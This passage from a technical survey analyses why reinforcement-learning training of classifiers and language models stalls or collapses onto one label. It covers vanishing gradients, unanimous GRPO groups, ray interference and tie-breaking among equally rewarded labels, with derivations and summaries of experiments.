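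A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Using $V(x)$ as the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so the gradient is the average of $(r-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The second factor has size at most $2L\gamma$, and the average of $|r-V|$ is at most $\sigma$, so the gradient has size at most $2L\gamma\sigma$. For a single label, the true gradient is smaller still. If the reward is 1 for the correct label and −1 for every other label, and the correct label has a probability of 0.01, then $\sigma$ is about 0.2. The theorem's bound is then $2.04\gamma$ and the shorter argument's is $0.40\gamma$, but the logit formula for policy gradient gives at most $0.028\gamma$. The theorem proves that the gradient vanishes, but its bound is a poor estimate of the gradient's size.

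The gradient can vanish even when the policy is not confident. A policy that splits its probability evenly among five wrong labels has a per-input entropy of 2.3 bits, but its gradient is zero because all its samples earn the same reward. Earlier work mostly covered policies that are almost certain of one output, which Razin and colleagues treat as a special case.

PPO and the Adam optimiser, both standard parts of the training method, don't solve the problem. PPO has the same vanishing gradient at the start of each round of updates, when the policy being trained is still identical to the one that produced the samples. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so an input with a tiny gradient still has a tiny share of the update.

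Razin and colleagues also extended the earlier two-label comparison of training times to any number of labels, for a linear classifier whose inputs do not interfere with one another. If the policy starts out wrong and gives all the wrong labels equal probability, the time until the correct label becomes the most probable grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ under the reward gradient and no faster than $\ln(1/\sigma)$ under cross-entropy. With rewards of 1 and −1, $\sigma^2$ is about $4p$ when the correct label's starting probability $p$ is small.

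### Experiments with exact gradients

Razin and colleagues first looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many inputs for which rewards were low and barely varied. On one of these, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, PPO moved the average training reward from 0.11 to about 0.10, while supervised training raised it to 0.49. On three other datasets PPO reached a slightly higher training reward than supervised training, so it was not weaker in general. But text generation has a huge number of possible outputs, so PPO might have failed only because it never sampled a good one.

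To rule this out, they used classification tasks, which have few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a ResNet18 on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and a small BERT model on sentence pairs from STS-B, whose similarity scores they rounded to six labels.

The first stage deliberately trained the model to give wrong labels. Each image had five acceptable labels, four of them random, and each sentence pair had three. After 1,000 epochs of cross-entropy training, the model spread its probability roughly evenly over each input's acceptable labels. In the second stage, each input had a single correct label with a reward of 1, and every other label had a reward of −1. For 90% of the inputs, the correct label was one of the old acceptable ones, so an image started with a probability of about 0.2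 on it and a reward standard deviation of about 0.8. For the other 10%, the correct label came from outside the old set, and the standard deviation started close to zero.

The second stage ran for 5,000 epochs. Reward training did well on the 90% but could not reach a high reward on the 10% in a reasonable time. Cross-entropy training quickly reached the maximum reward on both. Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference, and replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made the problem worse. In another version, a wrong label on the 10% earned 0.5 instead of −1. Those inputs therefore began with a fairly high average reward, but reward training still stalled, as the theorem predicts.

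These are older results with small models, and the experimenters deliberately built the bad starting point. They are still direct evidence about labelling, because training used complete information about every label's reward instead of sampling, and the policy learned too slowly to be useful even then.

### When every rollout earns the same reward

GRPO adds the effect of sampling, since a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward contributes no gradient. If each rollout is correct with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ contains both right and wrong answers is

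$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Chance that a rollout is correct | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The formula is symmetric, so with eight rollouts a policy that is right 99% of the time on an input also gets a mixed group only 7.7% of the time. This is harmless because the policy has little left to learn on that input. The damage comes from groups that are all wrong. Nearly 98% of inputs with $p=0.001$ produce no mixed group in three passes over a dataset.

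The average update shrinks much less than these percentages suggest. Suppose that the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Each rollout's own reward makes up $1/G$ of that mean, so the average update is $(1-1/G)$ times the full reward gradient. With eight rollouts, this factor is seven eighths for any value of $p$. At $p=0.01$, however, the full reward gradient is already small, and the update comes entirely from the 7.7% of groups that are mixed.

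*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives a similar calculation for a single rewarded answer. If each sample is that answer with probability $q$, a batch of $N$ samples misses it with probability $(1-q)^N$, and a single occurrence contributes $1/(Nq)$ times the answer's average contribution to the gradient. The paper derives this for samples from a modified policy, with a correction for the mismatch between the two policies, but it also holds when the policy samples from itself. For $q=0.001$ and $N=64$, about 94% of batches miss the answer, and a batch that contains it once gets nearly 16 times the average contribution, which can change the parameters abruptly.

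### Measurements of gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups are unanimous. They call the resulting loss of signal "gradient starvation". They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on GSM8K's school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

With groups of two, the average success rate at the start of training was 32.5%. If every problem had that success rate, 56% of groups would be unanimous. Nie and colleagues report 90%. The share was higher because success rates varied widely between problems. The model never solved 57.5% of them and always solved 22.5%. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%, which predicts that half of all groups of two will be unanimous, but every group is. For groups of two,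 the true share exceeds the prediction by twice the variance of the success rates. For larger groups, the true share is never below the prediction, by Jensen's inequality.

The 90% figure may be too high. The reported numbers agree exactly if the remaining 20% of problems all had a success rate of one half, which is what an estimate from only two rollouts per problem would give. In that case, 80% of the groups were unanimous, and the calculation added 10 points by treating rough estimates as true rates. A direct count avoids this problem. In one training run, 69% of 800 groups of four were unanimous (55% all wrong and 14.5% all right), compared with a predicted 32%.

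A collapsed classifier is an extreme case of uneven success rates. Suppose a dataset has four equally common labels, and the policy gives A a probability of 0.99 on every input and splits the rest equally among the other three. Its average success rate is 25%. If every input had that success rate, 90% of groups of eight would be mixed. In fact only 3.9% are, with 7.7% for inputs whose correct label is A and 2.6% for the others. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much signal remains, and it is better to count the mixed groups directly.

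Nie and colleagues tested whether a lack of signal was holding back learning by replacing the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1, even in a unanimous group. The model solved 25.5% of test problems before training. After 200 training steps with groups of four, it solved 28.4% when trained with the group mean and 73.8% when trained with the fixed reference. With groups of eight, the figures were 81.7% and 85.8%. Larger groups are less often unanimous, so the group-mean method's much better result with groups of eight supports the explanation that a lack of signal had held it back.

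The size of the gain is harder to trust because these scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. When Nie and colleagues sampled the answers instead, on 200 problems and with one trained model per method, the untrained model solved 81.4%, the group-mean model 85.3% and the fixed-reference model 93.2%. The fixed-reference model's lead over the group-mean model was 8 points, down from 45 with greedy decoding. The greedy scores may partly reflect answer format or length rather than mathematical ability. On a harder set of problems, with groups of eight, the fixed reference did slightly worse than the group mean (29.3% against 32.3%, three seeds each).

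A fixed reference also can't restore an average gradient that has nearly vanished. Nie and colleagues describe its signal as full strength in every group, but its average update is only twice the gradient of $p$. For the correct label's logit, that gradient is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 when $p=0.01$. In their experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model that rarely solved the problems stayed at 17.4% after 200 steps.

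### Rare successes and lucky guesses

When a group does contain one rare success, GRPO gives it a large weight. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong rollouts, the advantage of a correct one is

$$\hat A_+=\sqrt{n_-/n_+}.$$

If one sample in a group of sixteen is correct, it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87$, and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.26. If half the group is correct, each success gets 1. The larger advantage looks helpful for a collapsed policy, since the rare correct label is the one that needs to become more likely.

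Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that the same weighting can do harm when there are few possible answers. A model that picks one of $k$ labels at random is right with probability $1/k$, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Let $p_r$ be the chance that the model reaches the correct label by reasoning, and suppose that it otherwise guesses. Its total success rate is $p_r+(1-p_r)/k$, and the share of successes that come from reasoning is

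$$\frac{p_r}{p_r+(1-p_r)/k}.$$

If $p_r$ is 0.1, this share is 99% with a thousand labels, 31% with four and 18% with two. The part of the advantage that comes from guessing is called the spurious advantage.

With four labels, however, a model that guesses uniformly would rarely produce a weight of 3.87. It would get about four of sixteen rollouts right, and each correct one would then have a weight of 1.73. It gets exactly one right, which gives the weight of 3.87, only about 5% of the time. That weight is more typical of uniform guessing among sixteen labels, or of a collapsed policy that only occasionally outputs anything except its most common label.

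With clean labels, reinforcing a lucky guess makes the correct label more likely on that input. But if the reasoning had nothing to do with the input, reinforcing it can weaken the link between input and label, by making the same reasoning and label more likely on other inputs where that label is wrong. This effect should fade as wrong guesses on those inputs get negative advantages, but in the meantime a large weight on a single success makes the updates noisier.

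To remove the effect, Wang, Basu and colleagues gave every correct rollout the same weight and scaled the penalties for incorrect rollouts to balance the rewards. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with sixteen rollouts per problem. Compared with GRPO, their method raised accuracy from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, and from 65.6% to 71.9% on multiple-choice SAT questions. On MATH-500, where answers are free-form, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The reported SAT scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and the gain was four questions.

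This pattern fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect. The training problems were not multiple choice. They counted 56% of the problems as having answers from a limited set, but for nearly all of those a random guess would be right less than 5% of the time. Lucky guesses should therefore have been uncommon during training, so the gain on multiple-choice tests may have another cause. They did not test labelling tasks, where a random guess would be right much more often.

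### A label that is never tried again

In all the cases so far, the policy still samples the correct label now and then. But a greedy learner, which always chooses the label with the highest estimated reward, may stop trying the correct label. It then gets no more evidence about that label, so the label's low estimate never changes. Bandit researchers call this incomplete learning.

Suppose a learner treats a set of similar comments as one kind of input. Label D is correct for 60% of them, A for 30% and B for 10%. The learner tries each label once, on a different randomly chosen comment, and from then on always picks the label with the highest average reward. There is a 40% chance that D fails its only trial, and a 37% chance that at least one of A and B succeeds. Both happen in about 15% of runs. D's average is then 0, while a label that has succeeded once keeps an average above 0 however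 often it fails afterwards, so the learner never tries D again, no matter how much more data it gets. If it settles on A, it is right 30% of the time, when always picking D would make it right 60% of the time.

This trap depends on the learner keeping a separate average for each label. With two labels, a learner that knew exactly one was correct could treat every failure of A as a success for D, but this does not work with three or more. The trap also depends on the comments having different correct labels. If the learner saw the same comment every time, with noise-free 0/1 rewards, it could find the right label by trying each one once.

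A softmax policy will eventually retry a label it has stopped choosing, but a low sampling temperature can make the policy nearly greedy. With two labels, halving the temperature squares the odds. If the correct label has a probability of 0.01 at the normal temperature, it has about 0.0001 at half that temperature, and the share of groups of eight samples that contain both labels falls from 7.7% to 0.08%.

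If the classifier shares parameters across inputs, rewards for choosing D on some comments can also raise D's score on similar comments where the policy has stopped choosing it. A policy that outputs A for the whole dataset gets no such rewards because it never chooses D.

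## How one label takes over many different inputs

Shared parameters can help a policy recover a label it has stopped choosing, but they can also spread a label to inputs where it is wrong. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for this spread. Suppose the policy samples label $a$ on input $x$ and the sample has advantage $\hat A$. For a small step size $\eta$, the log-probability of label $a'$ on another input $x'$ then changes by about

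$$\eta\,\hat A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid x').$$

Rewarding $a$ on $x$ also makes $a'$ more likely on $x'$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions. In the simplest case, the policy treats all inputs alike, so every update applies in full to the whole dataset.

### A policy that cannot tell its inputs apart

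Suppose that label A is correct for 80% of examples and B for 20%, and that the policy gives A the same probability $p$ on every input. A new model with no useful features yet is in roughly this position. Its expected reward is

$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.2+0.6\,p.$$

The slope is 0.6 for every value of $p$, so the reward gradient always pushes $p$ towards 1. Cross-entropy training instead maximises $0.8\ln p+0.2\ln(1-p)$, whose derivative is

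$$\frac{0.8}{p}-\frac{0.2}{1-p}.$$

This is positive below $p=0.8$ and negative above it, so cross-entropy training stops at 0.8, the true share of A.

At $p=1$ the policy has 80% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, because it gets every A right and every B wrong. When labels are sampled at $p=0.8$, accuracy is 68% and balanced accuracy remains 50%. If the cross-entropy model always outputs its most probable label, it also answers A every time, so its outputs and scores are the same as the constant policy's.

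The two models differ in how easily they can recover once useful features develop. The cross-entropy model still gives B a probability of 0.2. On a single input where B is correct, the reward gradient takes 3.3 time units to raise that probability to 0.5, compared with 506 units if it starts at 0.001.

The drift towards A also slows as $p$ approaches 1, because the change in each logit contains the factor $p(1-p)$. With one logit per label and an even start, $p$ takes 11 time units to reach 0.9, 90 to reach 0.99 and about 840 to reach 0.999. A short period without useful features therefore does limited harm. The danger is greater if the features take a long time to develop, or if large steps push $p$ close to 1 early.

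With more than two labels, the average update still favours the most common one, by the same calculation. If label $a$ is correct for a share $s_a$ of the data, its logit changes at rate $\pi(a)(s_a-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average of the shares weighted by the policy's probabilities. Unequal classes can therefore explain a drift to the majority label. On a balanced dataset, all the shares are equal and the average update is zero, so a collapse there needs another explanation.

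### When the majority label is the best answer

Sometimes useful features never develop because the inputs contain too little information about the label. Suppose 20% of the examples in a dataset are labelled B and the rest A, and a certain phrase appears in 60% of the B examples and 20% of the A examples. The phrase is informative because it is three times as common among B examples. But examples with the phrase and label B make up only 12% of the dataset, while those with the phrase and label A make up 16%, so A is the better guess even when the phrase is present.

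| Policy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 50% |
| B if the phrase is present, otherwise A | 76% | 70% |

Using the phrase raises balanced accuracy by 20 points but lowers accuracy by 4. With an 80/20 split, a feature must be more than four times as common among B examples as among A examples for B to be the better guess. With a 99/1 split, it must be more than 99 times as common.

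If A is at least as likely as B to be correct on every input, always answering A maximizes accuracy. A policy that does this already earns the highest possible reward, so longer training or more rollouts won't make it use B. Better features might, and so might a different reward, such as one that gives rare classes more weight. Predicting hospital readmission may be such a task.

Collapse is a training failure when the model could represent a policy that earns more reward than the constant one, but training has not found it. The label counts look the same whether or not such a policy exists. One way to check is to train a supervised classifier on the same inputs and compare its accuracy on new examples with the share of the most common label. If the classifier reaches 90% on the 80/20 data, the constant policy is missing 10 points of available reward. A score of 80% suggests that no better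 policy exists, but this evidence is weaker because the classifier may itself have failed to learn. The comparison is also less reliable for a language model that reasons before it answers, since the reasoning may extract information that the classifier misses.

### Two inputs that share one bias

Reward training can move a policy towards giving every input the same label, even when that isn't optimal. On a balanced dataset with two labels and learnable inputs, such a policy earns only half the available reward. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows how this happens in a bandit with two equally common inputs. Label 1 is correct for input 1, and label 2 for input 2. A correct label earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0.

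The policy has a separate weight for each input, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and one shared bias, $b$, towards label 1. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the correct label on inputs 1 and 2:

$$J_1=\sigma(w_1+b),\qquad J_2=\sigma(w_2-b),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Raising $b$ makes label 1 more likely on both inputs, which increases $J_1$ and reduces $J_2$. With the parameters in the order $(w_1,w_2,b)$, the gradients are

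$$\nabla J_1=J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,0,1),\qquad \nabla J_2=J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,1,-1).$$

Schaul and colleagues measure interference as the cosine between these gradients. This cosine is $-1/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2)=-1/2$ for all parameter values, so a step that helps one input through the shared bias always hurts the other.

Write $g_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. On average, REINFORCE follows the sum of the two gradients. In continuous time, this gives

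$$\dot J_1=2g_1^2-g_1g_2,\qquad \dot J_2=2g_2^2-g_1g_2,$$

where a dot means rate of change. The positive term in each equation is the rate at which a single input with two labels learns by itself, and the negative term is the effect of the other input through the bias.

Take a policy with $J_1=0.5$ and $J_2=0.1$. Then $g_1=0.25$ and $g_2=0.09$, so

$$\dot J_1=2(0.25)^2-(0.25)(0.09)=0.1025,$$

$$\dot J_2=2(0.09)^2-(0.25)(0.09)=-0.0063.$$

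Total reward is rising, yet the correct label on input 2 is becoming less likely. Integrating the equations numerically from this point shows $J_2$ falling to about 0.084 before it recovers. It reaches 0.5 after about 18 time units, compared with 6.6 with training on input 2 alone.

In general, $J_2$ falls whenever $g_1$ is more than twice $g_2$. When both probabilities are small, this simply means that $J_1$ is more than twice $J_2$. Schaul and colleagues call the regions where only one input improves "winner-take-all". If both probabilities start near zero and every direction from zero is equally likely, the chance of starting in such a region is

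$$\frac4\pi\arctan\frac12\approx 59\%.$$

Learning stops completely at four points:

| $J_1$ | $J_2$ | Label given to input 1 | Label given to input 2 | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Stable |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Saddle |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Saddle |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Unstable |

A saddle point draws in training runs from some directions and pushes them away in others. Here the saddle points are the two policies that give both inputs the same label. A run can approach one of them, slow down for a long time and then move on to the correct solution.

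Schaul and colleagues call the slow stretch a plateau. The plateaus they derive lie on the line $J_2=1-J_1$, where total reward grows at the rate

$$\epsilon=2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2.$$

On that line, the policy gives label 1 probability $J_1$ on input 1 and $1-J_2=J_1$ on input 2. The label is therefore independent of the input, so their mutual information is zero. If the policy also gives one label nearly all the probability, $\epsilon$ is tiny.

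The equations also show that, with two labels, the lagging input's correct label can lose probability only while $J_1+J_2$ is below 1, when the policy is doing worse than random guessing. A new policy that gives both labels equal probability starts with $J_1+J_2=1$ and $J_1=J_2$, so under average updates it goes straight to the correct solution. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that a low starting reward is artificial with two actions but consider it plausible with many. For example, a new classifier with a hundred labels is right only 1% of the time.

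### Why cross-entropy training avoids the plateau

Cross-entropy training on the same two inputs has the same interference of −1/2, but its equation for input 2 is

$$\dot J_2=J_2(1-J_2)\,(1-2J_2+J_1).$$

At $J_1=0.5$ and $J_2=0.1$, $J_2$ grows at a rate of 0.117 and $J_1$ at only 0.025, so the input that is further behind now learns faster. Interference can still make input 2's correct label less likely, but only when input 2 is well ahead, with $J_2$ above $(1+J_1)/2$. The saddle points disappear, and learning stops only at the correct solution.

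Plateaus occur only when inputs conflict through shared parameters and an input with low reward produces a weak learning signal. On-policy reward training meets the second condition because the policy rarely samples a correct label that has a low probability. Without shared parameters, the policy still learns such labels slowly, but updates on other inputs don't lower their probabilities.

*Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) studies this second ingredient separately, using 100 independent inputs with ten labels each. With a baseline of zero, inputs that the policy already labels well dominate the reward update, while cross-entropy training weights all inputs equally. The policy therefore improves faster on some inputs than on others, but each input has its own direction in parameter space, so the most probable label for one input can't take over another.

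### How often runs stall

Schaul and colleagues simulated the two-input bandit, starting with the correct labels at an average probability of 0.1. Each update used one sample per input. About 20% of the on-policy runs crossed a very flat plateau, with $\epsilon$ at or below $10^{-5}$. On the line $J_2=1-J_1$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ means the policy gives the same label a probability of about 99.8% on both inputs. With noise-free updates from the same starting reward, about half of the runs met a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. Runs were more likely to stall when the two inputs started with very different probabilities.

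The flat plateaus vanished when the experimenters used separate parameters for the two inputs, drew training labels uniformly at random, or switched to supervised training. These controls are the strongest evidence because each removes either the conflict between inputs or the link between current reward and learning speed. Adding capacity with deeper or wider networks did not qualitatively change the results.

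With more inputs, each with a different correct label, the plateaus became longer. In runs with eight inputs and eight labels, the policy typically learned about three inputs before its first plateau. It then learned most of the others one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the last labels lose probability throughout the earlier stages, so they start very low. An update that helps a late label may also disturb the labels already learned, whose next updates then undo part of the late label's progress.

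Adding labels that were never correct made the task easier, as long as the starting reward stayed the same. Training on any input lowers the shared biases for those labels, which makes them less likely to be chosen for every other input too. The severity of the problem therefore doesn't depend only on the number of labels.

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) replicated the result with five inputs and five labels. A correct label received a reward of 1 on 80% of trials, and a wrong label did on 20%. With shared biases, the last input took about 400 times as many steps to learn as the first, on average. With a separate network for each input, it took about twice as many. Independent learners also finish at different times, but their much smaller gap supports the idea that sharing delays the later inputs.

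Rabinowitz also tested a recurrent network that had already trained on many such bandits, in which the correct label for one input gave no information about the others. On a new bandit, the last input took 4.3 times as long to learn as the first, compared with 3.9 times when separate networks handled the inputs. A learner that already treats the inputs as independent can therefore avoid most of the interference. A pretrained language model may also be able to distinguish its inputs from the start, but this experiment supports that only weakly, because the recurrent network had already practised almost exactly the same task.

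In these toy bandit problems, every input is perfectly identified and has a different correct label. A real dataset has many inputs per class, and learning one often helps with similar ones. The saddle points also don't trap a policy forever, so the theory predicts long delays rather than permanent collapse. Schaul and colleagues stress that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning. Some complex systems that learn many tasks at once show none, perhaps because useful transfer between tasks outweighs the conflicts or because common training techniques reduce them.

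Plotting the accuracy of each class separately for each run can help detect ray interference in a classifier. Some classes would stall or get worse while others improve, followed by a late recovery. Averaging over many runs can hide this pattern because different runs stall at different times.

### Unequal classes and weak features together

The 80/20 calculation assumed a policy with no features, while the ray interference bandit gave every input a perfect feature. An appendix to *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language-model agents, analyses a case in between. It uses a bandit with two contexts, described by the feature pairs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Action 1 is best in the first context and action 2 in the second. The best action earns a reward of 0.6 and the other earns 0.4. Each action has one weight, which multiplies its feature, and one bias,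 which applies in both contexts.

When the two contexts are equally common, the biases stay at zero on average and the weights grow until the policy chooses correctly in both. When the first context makes up 80% of the data, the biases initially change faster than the weights. Chen and colleagues' equations imply that, if all parameters start at zero, the log-odds of the best action rise at a rate of 0.076 in the common context and fall at 0.074 in the rare one. With balanced data, both rise, but at only 0.001. The features differ so little between contexts that learning to use them is much slower than learning a general preference for action 1.

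In a simulation with 800,000 updates of 128 samples each, the policy trained on the 80/20 mix preferred action 1 in both contexts throughout the period shown. In theory, the policy would eventually learn the rare context, because the weights can grow without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore call this "transient collapse".

Weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small, made the collapse persist. With a decay strength of $10^{-4}$, training settled on a policy that still preferred action 1 in both contexts. Policies trained with 40% to 60% of the data from the first context remained close to the balanced solution. Those trained with 30% or less, or 70% or more, strongly favoured one action in both contexts.

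This example also shows how to tell an optimum from a training failure. On the 80/20 mix, a constant policy can score at most $0.4+0.2\times0.8=0.56$. The policy trained on balanced data scores 0.5693 on any mix, even after subtracting the weight-decay penalty, so always choosing action 1 is a training failure. On a 90/10 mix, the limit for a constant policy is 0.58, which is above 0.5693, so this comparison no longer proves that a better policy exists under the penalty.

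### Tests with language models

Researchers have looked for the same kind of interference in language models, mostly using mathematics problems instead of inputs with fixed labels. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 256 hard problems that it almost never solved. In other runs they added 256 easier problems, which the model solved about 30% or 60% of the time. If skills transferred well, the easier problems should have helped with the hard ones.

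Adding the 30% problems sped up early progress on the hard problems, but the share of hard problems that the model could solve in 32 attempts then levelled off lower than when it trained on the hard problems alone. With the 60% problems, the model solved even fewer hard problems. When the model trained on just one hard problem and one unrelated easy problem, it improved quickly on the easy one and stagnated on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the hard problem still took many more training steps than it did alone.

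Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference. The hard-only runs make that explanation more convincing. They also have few successful rollouts, so that shortage alone can't explain why adding easy problems makes the result worse. However, the learning curves don't show which updates conflict, and a model that fails a mathematics problem hasn't necessarily begun giving it the easy problem's answer.

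Nguyen and colleagues measured more directly how each update affects other problems. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked the probability of correct solutions that the original model had written for those other problems. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered these probabilities. Average accuracy on four test sets rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the original model's after about 300 steps.

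The falling probabilities are ambiguous because a model can replace one correct solution with another to the same problem. The drop in problems solved is better evidence of real losses. A change in reasoning style is closer to one label spreading across inputs. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva, one of the test sets. During training, ordinary language displaced code on Minerva too, and performance fell on the problems the model had previously approached with code.

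Other results suggest that interference between tasks is often small. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone with one trained on several domains. On 30 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each, the multi-domain model did better on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. A 16 to 11 split could easily arise by chance, so it is stronger evidence against severe interference than for a benefit from mixing.

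*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that averaging the parameters of models trained separately by reinforcement learning can reduce single-attempt accuracy, but that the gap nearly disappears for most tasks when each model gets 16 attempts. This suggests that the learned changes are fairly compatible. The experiment doesn't directly test ray interference, because each model trained alone, so success on one task couldn't affect what the model sampled on another.

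*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on a second domain typically lowers a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on the first. The model had stopped training on the first domain, so the later data could not correct the damage. A classifier that trains on all its classes together has more chance to recover.

Some inputs may also stay unlearned even when their gradients do not conflict with those of other inputs. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found hard problems that a model failed to learn even when some of its rollouts were correct. The gradients of these problems had low similarity to those of other examples, so progress on other examples gives little help with them. Ray interference, by contrast, requires opposing gradients. A classifier that neglects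 a class could have either problem, and comparing the gradients of its classes would help to tell which.

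## What happens when several labels earn the same reward

Some inputs have several acceptable labels, like the photographs of a dog with a ball. If each acceptable label earns 1 and every other label earns 0, the expected reward is the total probability the policy gives the acceptable labels, however it is divided among them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that outputs only correct answers is optimal under such a reward, so the training dynamics determine which of these policies the learner reaches.

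When annotators disagree, their labels earn the same reward only under some reward rules. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and 40% call it clean. If the reward is 1 for any label that at least one annotator chose, the two labels tie. If the reward is 1 only when the policy's label matches that of one randomly drawn annotator, "toxic" earns 0.6 on average and "clean" earns 0.4, so the best policy always answers "toxic".

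The harm from losing a label also depends on what the set of labels means. Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, distinguish two cases. In partial label learning, one label in the set is true but nobody knows which. In disjunctive supervision, any label in the set is acceptable. A policy that settles on one label early may be wrong in partial label learning, but in disjunctive supervision it loses only variety.

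### Two correct labels and one wrong one

The following derivation is original and does not come from a published paper. Labels 1 and 2 earn 1 and label 3 earns 0. Their probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $w$, and each has its own logit. The mean reward is $1-w$, so the logit formula for exact policy gradient gives

$$\dot z_1=p_1w,\qquad \dot z_2=p_2w,\qquad \dot z_3=-w(1-w).$$

Both correct logits rise, but the likelier label's logit rises faster. The gap between them grows at the rate $w(p_1-p_2)$.

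Write $S$ for the sum of the three exponentials $e^{z_a}$, so that $p_1=e^{z_1}/S$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-z_1}=-e^{-z_1}p_1w=-\frac{w}{S},$$

and $e^{-z_2}$ changes at the same rate. The difference $e^{-z_1}-e^{-z_2}$ therefore stays constant throughout training. If label 1 starts ahead, the constant $C=e^{-z_2}-e^{-z_1}$ is positive. As training goes on, $z_1$ grows without limit and $e^{-z_1}$ goes to zero, so $e^{-z_2}$ approaches $C$. The second logit can never rise above $\ln(1/C)$, and label 1 slowly takes all the probability.

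The speed follows from the sum of the logits, which also stays constant and can be set to zero. Late in training, $w\approx e^{z_3-z_1}\approx Ce^{-2z_1}$ and $\dot z_1\approx w$, which gives $e^{2z_1}\approx 2Ct$. It follows that

$$w\approx\frac{1}{2t},\qquad p_2\approx\frac{1}{C^{3/2}\sqrt{2t}}.$$

The wrong label disappears like one over time, and the less likely correct label like one over the square root of time. Here is an example that starts with "dog" at 50%, "ball" at 25% and the wrong label "cat" at 25%:

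| Time | Dog | Ball | Cat (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 23.0% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 87.7% | 11.7% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 4.2% | 0.054% |
| 10,000 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0.005% |

At time 100, the policy earns 99.4% of the available reward, and "ball" still has nearly 12% of the probability. Most of the later decline in "ball" is very slow and barely changes the reward curve. With a step size of 0.01, reaching time 10,000 takes a million updates on this one photograph. If "cat" again starts at 25% but "dog" and "ball" split the rest 51 to 49, "ball" needs about 850,000 time units to fall to 10%. If "dog" and "ball" start exactly equal, $C$ is zero and they stay equal. Exact gradients therefore produce a collapse in the limit, but they can't explain a fast collapse from a nearly even start.

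Supervised training can break ties in the same way. A common loss for inputs with several allowed labels is

$$-\log\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}}\pi(a\mid x).$$

Another option is to minimise the negative log of the allowed labels' total probability. Apart from its sign, the gradient of this loss on one input is the reward gradient divided by that total, so with exact gradients the probabilities follow the same path as under reward training, but at a different speed. Zombori and colleagues prove that this loss favours some allowed labels over others. They demonstrated this with a single-layer network that had 100 outputs and one training example with three allowed labels. The allowed label with the highest initial probability ended up with all the probability. Their alternative, Libra-loss, raises the logits of the allowed labels equally, which keeps the ratios between their probabilities constant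 and so preserves any initial imbalance.

Unlike reinforcement learning, ordinary cross-entropy training fits the frequencies of the targets. If "dog" is the target in half of the examples and "ball" in the other half, the model learns to give the two labels equal probability.

### How sampling breaks an even tie

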